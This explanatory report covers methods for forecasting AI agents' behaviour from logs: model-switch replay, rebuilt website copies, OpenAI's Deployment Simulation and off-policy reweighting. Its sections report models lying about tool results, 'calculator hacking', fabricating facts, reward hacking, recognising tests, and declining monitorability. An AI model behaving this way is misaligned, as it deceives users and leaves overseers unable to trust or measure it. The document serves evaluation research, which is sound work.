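Companies often want to switch between a cheap model and an expensive one during a task, and developers often assess such switches by looking up logged results. This works for a single question, which stays the same whichever model answers it. But an agent's action determines what it sees next, so changing the model affects every later decision.

In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) measured the error by switching models partway through a task. Two small Qwen models, with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters, worked on coding tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. After each run, Gonuguntla rebuilt the environment as it stood 30 and 70 per cent of the way through by re-executing the recorded commands in a fresh container. From each point, one continuation used the other model, and a second used the original model for comparison. Of the 11,702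 re-executed commands, 99.99 per cent gave the same success or error code as before, so faulty restores probably don't explain the results.

The table shows how much of the original run's remaining actions a continuation repeated before it first differed:

| Original model | Point of the switch | After switching models | With the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 3.2% | 27.3% |
| Small | 70% | 34.4% | 62.7% |
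| Large | 30% | 8.0% | 73.8% |
| Large | 70% | 39.4% | 85.8% |

After an early switch, an evaluator relying on the old log would therefore judge at least 92 per cent of the later decisions in situations that never arose. The last column shows that a log does not reliably predict even the behaviour of the model that produced it. The small model often diverged from its own recorded run at temperature zero, probably because of how the server ran it.

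Gonuguntla also tested a method that stitches logs together, predicting the result of a switched run from the second model's own complete run on the same task. The predictions matched the real outcomes 97 to 100 per cent of the time, but only because nearly every run failed. The method predicted failure for all three switched runs that succeeded, and success for two that failed. Always predicting failure would have produced three errors instead of five.

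Five cases are too few to estimate how often stitched logs get outcomes wrong, and the models solved at most 3 per cent of the tasks on their own. The study also doesn't show that stitching would rank methods for switching models in the wrong order. The evidence that later actions change is much stronger, because the change appeared in all six sets of runs. An evaluator who replaces the refund agent's model should therefore expect many misses from a recording made with the old model, and should plan for live continuations in a restored environment.

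### Rebuilding a site from its recorded behaviour

An evaluator can also use the recording to build a working copy of the site. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) automates this. A program explores a real website and saves its pages, images and styles, along with what the screen showed before and after each action. A language model then writes a local site that reproduces this behaviour, with its own stored data and a way to reset it. A separate checker, which can't edit the code, compares the copy with the recording. If the recording shows that the copy is wrong, the language model repairs it. If the recording is unclear, the system returns to the real site to capture more.

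Xie and colleagues built copies of 244 sites. For the 84 sites with cost records, the models cost an average of $2.63 per site, excluding some calls and all other computing. Unlike an archive, the copies can respond to new combinations of actions. An agent can save an item, find it again on another page, and start over after a reset.

The builder's own tests did not reliably show whether a copy was right. They passed in 219 of 229 historical reports, but the separate checker found faults in 39 of the 229 cases, spread over 22 sites. In one case, the builder's check of images and other files had passed even though some of the files were broken and others still loaded from outside the copy. Only one of the 39 comparisons definitely involved the same version of a site, so these figures can't show how often the builder's tests miss faults.

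A copy can also look right but work badly. Xie and colleagues compared their WebAnything copies of five sites with copies from WebHarbor, a project in which people and coding agents build copies together. Reviewers who did not know which was which preferred WebAnything's pages in 12 of 14 comparisons and judged the other two equal. But WebAnything's copies passed 19 of 30 tests of searching, form-filling and other functions, while WebHarbor's passed 23.

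The most serious errors may involve rules that nobody triggered during the capture. Suppose the shop's real site requires a manager's approval for refunds above $200, but the explorer requested only small ones. The builder can't see the shop's private code, so the copy may pay a $900 refund immediately. A recording would produce a miss here, but the copy returns a normal-looking confirmation, and the evaluator counts a failure that the real site would have prevented.

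To estimate how often a copy is wrong, the evaluator can withhold some of the captured actions from the builder and then try them on the copy. If 100 withheld actions, chosen at random, all give the right result, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3 per cent per action. At that limit, about a quarter of ten-action runs would contain an error. The limit applies only to actions like those in the capture, so the evaluator also has to try other cases that matter to the claim, such as large refunds and expired deadlines, using a test account if the shop offers one.

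## Forecasting deployment behaviour from recorded conversations

A recording of a whole run becomes much less useful once a new model acts differently from the recorded one. But a company with a working agent has thousands of recorded conversations, and it can use the beginning of each one without relying on the rest. If the shop wants to put a new model in its refund agent, it can show the model real conversations up to a customer's message, collect one new response to each, and count how many responses break the refund rules.

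OpenAI calls this method Deployment Simulation and has compared the forecasts with how its models behaved after release. An older approach, off-policy evaluation, gives more weight to complete logged runs that the new model would be more likely to produce. It needs no new responses, but its estimates become unreliable when runs are long.

### One new response to each conversation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps. The shop could apply them as follows:

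1. Sample real prefixes. Pick customer messages at random from recent conversations with the old agent. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest.
2. Let the new model write the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real one.
3. Grade the responses. An automated audit first looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before. The shop then fixes one grader for each kind that it wants to track.
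4. Forecast a rate. The share of responses that a grader flags is the forecast for that misbehaviour.
5. Check the forecast after release, by running the same graders on the new agent's real conversations.

The customer's last message comes before the response under test, and the grader judges only that response. The evaluation therefore doesn't need the customer's reaction, and nobody has to return the customer to an earlier state. Every message in the prefix comes from a real person, which avoids the errors of simulated users.

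The method misses whatever happens after the new response. Suppose the old agent refused a refund, while the new one asks whether a manager has approved it. The question breaks no rule, so the grader passes it. In real use, the customer might say yes and the agent might then issue the refund. The method can also record failures that the new agent would not produce in real use. If the old agent promised an exception earlier in the conversation, the new one may keep that promise and fail, although it would never have made the promise itself.

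The forecast is also a rate per response. If 1 per cent of responses break a rule and each conversation has six responses, between 1 and 6 per cent of conversations contain a violation, depending on how much the violations cluster in the same conversations. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. Their main tests used ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so the result is weak evidence about agents that take many steps.

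### How the forecasts compared with real use

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results may not hold for those cases.

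For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and nine concern conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned. They registered forecasts in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new ones on 20 April, after the model's release but a day before they looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

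OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of challenging prompts, real requests that made earlier models misbehave, covering nine kinds of disallowed content. Over three releases, the real rates for those nine kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5 13 times. Deployment Simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92 per cent), while the challenging prompts did so for seven (54 per cent). When the researchers included the kinds of misbehaviour that the prompts don't cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84 per cent of the large changes.

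The simulation was right in 12 cases and the challenging prompts in seven. The difference comes from five cases in which only the simulation was right. If the two methods were equally good, a split of five to none would still occur about 6 per cent of the time. Three of the five cases concerned extremism, where no model failed any challenging prompt, so the prompts predicted no change. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the challenging prompts nine.

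The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be 15 or 6.7. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 responses:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
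|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of finishing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The forecast of how often this would happen was 21 times too low. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2's rate would have been much closer.

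That simple assumption did about as well as the simulation overall. To compare them, Williams and colleagues gave each forecast p the score

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N

where K is the number of real responses with the misbehaviour and N is the number examined. A lower score is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66 in a test for an improvement). The common kinds of misbehaviour dominate this average. The gain on lying about tools almost cancelled the loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference.

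In 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. Looking only at these categories favours the simulation, because the old rate is wrong by at least that factor in all of them. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change this much, so a developer can't decide in advance when to trust the simulation over the old rate. A large gap between the two is still a good reason to investigate.

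The evidence that the simulation beats challenging prompts at predicting rates is also weaker than it first appeared. The registered analysis gave p = 0.006. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found an error that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were. Correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047, and they no longer describe the result as confirmatory.

The method can only count misbehaviour that appears in its sample, and OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Rare-event methods that fork or reweight runs might lower this limit. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting the estimate to account for it.

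The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has had one real test. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. But calculator hacking was fairly common, so this doesn't show that the audit would detect rarer misbehaviour.

### Separating two sources of error

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because people start different conversations with the new model. Williams and colleagues separated these causes after GPT-5.4's release by running it on two sets of prefixes, one from GPT-5.2's conversations and one from its own:

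forecast/actual = (rate on GPT-5.2 prefixes/rate on GPT-5.4 prefixes) × (rate on GPT-5.4 prefixes/actual rate)

In the first ratio, the model and the simulated environment are the same, so only the choice of prefixes can cause a difference. In the second, the prefixes come from the model's own real use, so a difference suggests an error from the simulated environment. The two errors can partly cancel. If old prefixes made a forecast 20 per cent too high and the environment then halved it, the final forecast would be 60 per cent of the true rate.

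The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated responses with different software from what serves ChatGPT, and they have since corrected this mismatch.

Before any release, the shop can measure its environment error by running the old model on prefixes from that model's own conversations and comparing the simulated failure rate with the known one. If the simulation produces half as many forbidden refunds as the real logs contain, the shop should repair the simulation before using it on a new model.

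The prefix error is harder to measure early because it depends on conversations that haven't happened yet. Using the most recent conversations may help, because rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. However, OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during those weeks. Even recent prefixes can't show what customers will ask after the shop adds a feature. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI used the method on recent GPT-5.4 traffic and warned that the estimates reflect a particular point in time.

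### Simulating a coding agent's tools

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls before it finishes one response, and those calls depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on the live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to forecast. Williams and colleagues therefore used a language model to write the tools' responses.

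They tested this on about 120,000 recorded runs in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 wrote the new final turns, and GPT-5.4 played the tools. The researchers gave this tool simulator four kinds of help:

- the original run, so that it could answer an identical call with the recorded response and reproduce problems such as a lost connection;
- the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could run the agent's commands and return the real output;
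- a searchable database of tool calls and responses from other conversations;
- read-only access to network services.

A second model, the discriminator, then received the same prefix with two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and had to identify the real one. It chose simulated endings produced without the extra help 11.6 per cent of the time, and those produced with all four kinds 49.5 per cent of the time, which is almost exactly what guessing would give.

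#### Plausible responses can still be wrong

A discriminator can reject a response that looks odd, but it can't check a response against facts it isn't given. Suppose the refund agent looks up an order and the simulator replies that it arrived on 3 March and is refundable, when the shop's database lists it as a final sale. Both records look normal, so the discriminator can't tell which is real, and a simulator that invented every order record could still score 50 per cent. But the grader's verdict depends on whether the order is refundable.

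Small errors also add up over a run, as they do in a rebuilt copy of a website. The simulator has to record every change, so that each lookup after a refund shows the refund.

The discriminator in this test was based on GPT-5.4, like the simulator, so it may share the simulator's blind spots. The researchers also alternated between improving the simulator's instructions and the discriminator's over eight rounds, so the final score applies to that pair and may not hold against a different discriminator.

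A second check compared rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 continued its own recorded runs with simulated tools, its rates were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This is better evidence for a forecast, because the forecast predicts a rate. But a model continuing its own runs will often repeat the recorded calls, which the simulator can answer from the record. A different model departs from the recorded calls sooner. In Gonuguntla's coding experiments, the first action after an early switch to another model differed from the recorded one in about three quarters of cases, compared with 35 and 6 per cent when the two original models continued their own runs.

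The shop can test the simulator's facts directly by sending a random sample of the simulated tool calls to a restored copy of the database. It should compare both sets of answers on the values that affect the verdict, such as the amount and the final-sale label, and ignore the wording. If the copy can answer every call, the shop doesn't need a simulator for that tool.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

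A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with customers. OpenAI notes that this has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of such awareness in GPT-5.2 using three measures. A detector, also GPT-5.2, read each complete transcript and decided whether it came from a test. Two monitors read the model's written reasoning, one for statements that it was in an alignment test and one for any thoughts about how people would oversee or grade it. The table gives the share of transcripts that each one flagged:

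| Source of the transcripts | Looks like a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the grader) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

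The detector relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Real conversations rarely contain these clues, and only the last response in a simulated transcript is artificial. The similarity in the first column therefore comes largely from reusing real conversations, which is the method's advantage. An agent's transcript contains more artificial text because the simulator also writes the tools' responses, so these results may not carry over to agents.

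These results may not carry over to newer models either. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, mentioned being evaluated much more often than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI. OpenAI's system card for Astra also reports a decrease in monitorability, which is how much a model's reasoning reveals to a monitor. This affects the forecasts because the graders for the nine kinds of misconduct read the model's reasoning. For example, the grader for fabricated facts checks whether the reasoning shows that the model knew a claim was false. If models write less of this down, the graders will miss more failures both before and after release, and a forecast could match the measured rate while both are too low.

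### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can't see OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final response.

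Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. An outside evaluator could therefore use WildChat to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to rank two similar models with much confidence.

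Some errors are also much larger than the average. Sheahan and Carroll's *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) extended the test to five models and found that 95 per cent of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations contain no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consist of a single greeting, so few resemble an agent's work.

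Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misconduct rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each response contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, the two rankings nearly matched (rank correlation 0.97). Petri invents its own scenarios, so the agreement suggests that the ranking doesn't depend on one set of prompts. It doesn't show that either method predicts real rates of misaligned behaviour for the other companies' models, since only OpenAI has compared such forecasts with private data. Because WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, it may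 also be a better guide to OpenAI's models than to others.

### Reweighting runs that have already happened

The shop could also try to forecast the new model's failure rate from the old agent's complete runs. The new model would only calculate how likely it would have been to take each recorded action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of that field, defines off-policy evaluation as estimating one policy's performance from data that another policy produced. It traces the use of importance sampling for this purpose to a 2000 paper by Precup, Sutton and Singh. The weights are the same probability ratios as in the rare-failure estimates, with the old agent now as the substitute.

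#### A case where it works

Reweighting works best when each run has only one decision. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) tested new ways of choosing the main story on Yahoo's home page. For some visitors, Yahoo had picked the story at random and logged whether they clicked. The researchers ran the new algorithm on each of these visits in turn and kept the visit only if the algorithm chose the story that the visitor had actually seen.

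This method is called replay, but it does not serve recorded responses as replay for agents does. Because the stories were originally chosen at random, the visits it keeps are a fair sample of all visits, and their click rate is an unbiased estimate of the click rate the new algorithm would have had. With K stories to choose from, the method keeps one visit in K. The log held about 40 million events, with about 20 stories available at any time, so roughly two million would remain. The estimates came very close to the click rates of visitors who had seen the tested selection live.

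The proof assumes that visits are independent and come from an unchanging distribution. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) argues that news recommendation badly violates the assumption of an unchanging distribution. A story stays active for a few hours to two days, and people click on it less as it ages. An algorithm that learns from clicks sees only one visit in 20 during the test, so the story may be gone before the algorithm has learned as much as it would in real use. Collecting a longer log doesn't help, because the later visits concern different stories.

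#### What the log has to contain

An agent's log must meet two conditions. First, it must record how likely the old agent was to take each action it took. Li, Chu and colleagues knew these probabilities because Yahoo chose the stories at random. The shop would need token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. If an agent has only a few possible actions, an evaluator can estimate the probabilities from how often it takes each one. This doesn't work for free text, because an agent almost never writes the same long message twice.

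The second condition is overlap, which means the old agent must have had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. If the old refund agent never offered store credit, its log contains no customer responses to such an offer. Li, Bi and Ding (2026) point out in *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* that collecting more runs from the old policy can't fill such a gap.

#### Why the weights collapse over long runs

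Even when both conditions hold, the weights become useless as runs get longer. Suppose the old agent chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, while the new one takes the first action 72 per cent of the time. A step's weight is 0.72/0.5 = 1.44 for the first action and 0.28/0.5 = 0.56 for the second. Under the old agent, these weights average 1 and their second moment (the average of their squares) is about 1.2.

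The weight of a run is the product of its steps' weights. If the steps are independent, the second moments multiply too, so after 30 steps the second moment is 1.2³⁰, or about 237. As a rule of thumb, n weighted runs give about as much information as n divided by the second moment:

| Steps in a run | Second moment of the weights | What 10,000 logged runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 8,333 runs |
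| 10 | 6.2 | 1,615 runs |
| 30 | 237 | 42 runs |
| 50 | 9,100 | 1 run |

After 50 steps, one or two runs with enormous weights can determine the estimate. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named this problem in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, by analogy with the "curse of dimensionality".

For language models, the collapse comes much sooner because each step is a piece of text, and its weight is a product over perhaps a hundred tokens. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, measured the weights on four agent benchmarks, using small models that mostly differed only in their later training. Within each benchmark, the weights spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude.

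They then tested whether importance sampling could rank agents by performance. In most of their tests, the agents were five versions of one model that replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking. The average for importance sampling was −0.61, so it tended to rank the worse versions higher. Dividing the weights by their total raised the average to 0.48, but the estimate then depended on a single run. The researchers attribute its best results to rounding errors. These methods had an advantage over ordinary evaluators, because the researchers supplied them with the old model's probabilities.

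#### Ways around the collapse

An evaluator can leave out the weights of any steps that come after a reward, since later actions can't affect it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, says that the variance of the estimate often remains too high even then. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) proves that leaving out these weights doesn't always reduce the variance in runs of limited length. It makes no difference for the refund agent, because the grader grades the run at the end, after every step.

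Liu, Tang and colleagues instead weight each state by how often each policy reaches it, which avoids the long product. In one of their examples, an agent walks around a circle, and the old policy prefers clockwise by the same margin as the new one prefers anticlockwise. Both policies visit every point equally often, so only the weight of the current step matters. The method depends on different runs passing through the same states. An agent that keeps the whole conversation in its context almost never returns to an earlier state, because each step adds to the context. Paths rarely merge in an exhaustive search for the same reason.

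A third approach builds a model of the environment from the logs. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes doubly robust estimators, which use weights to correct such a model's prediction. They give good estimates if either the model is accurate or the old policy's probabilities are known. A doubly robust estimator had an average rank correlation of −0.15 with the agents of Liu, Xiong and colleagues, where the weights had collapsed.

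Their own method drops the weights and lets the new agent act in a learned simulation of the environment. Its average rank correlation was 0.82, which is promising, but telling a working agent from versions that act at random is easier than telling two good agents apart. The uncertainty is also large because each test had only five versions. On one benchmark, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation ran from −0.91 to 1. The test measured only the ranking, so it doesn't show that the simulation predicts failure rates correctly.

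Where the evaluator can run even a few new tests, Li, Bi and Ding show how to choose them. Their method compares how often the new policy takes each action in each state with how often the log contains it, then directs the new tests to the largest gaps. Their bound on the error is proportional to

(1/n) Σ d²/q

where n is the number of runs, d is the new policy's share of visits to a state and action, and q is that pair's share in the combined data. The sum is the second moment of the weights again, and its lowest possible value is 1.

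Suppose the new refund agent offers store credit in 10 per cent of disputes, while the old one offered it in 0.1 per cent. The sum is 0.1²/0.001 + 0.9²/0.999, or about 10.8. If the shop adds enough targeted tests to raise the share of store-credit offers in its data to 5 per cent, the sum falls to about 1.05. The shop can run those tests on restored copies of its database, but it still needs people or simulated customers to respond to the offers. Li, Bi and Ding tested the method on a grid, a simulated moon landing and driving data, where a state is a short list of numbers. For a language-model agent, the evaluator would first have to group conversations into a manageable number of states, and a poor grouping would make the estimate inaccurate.
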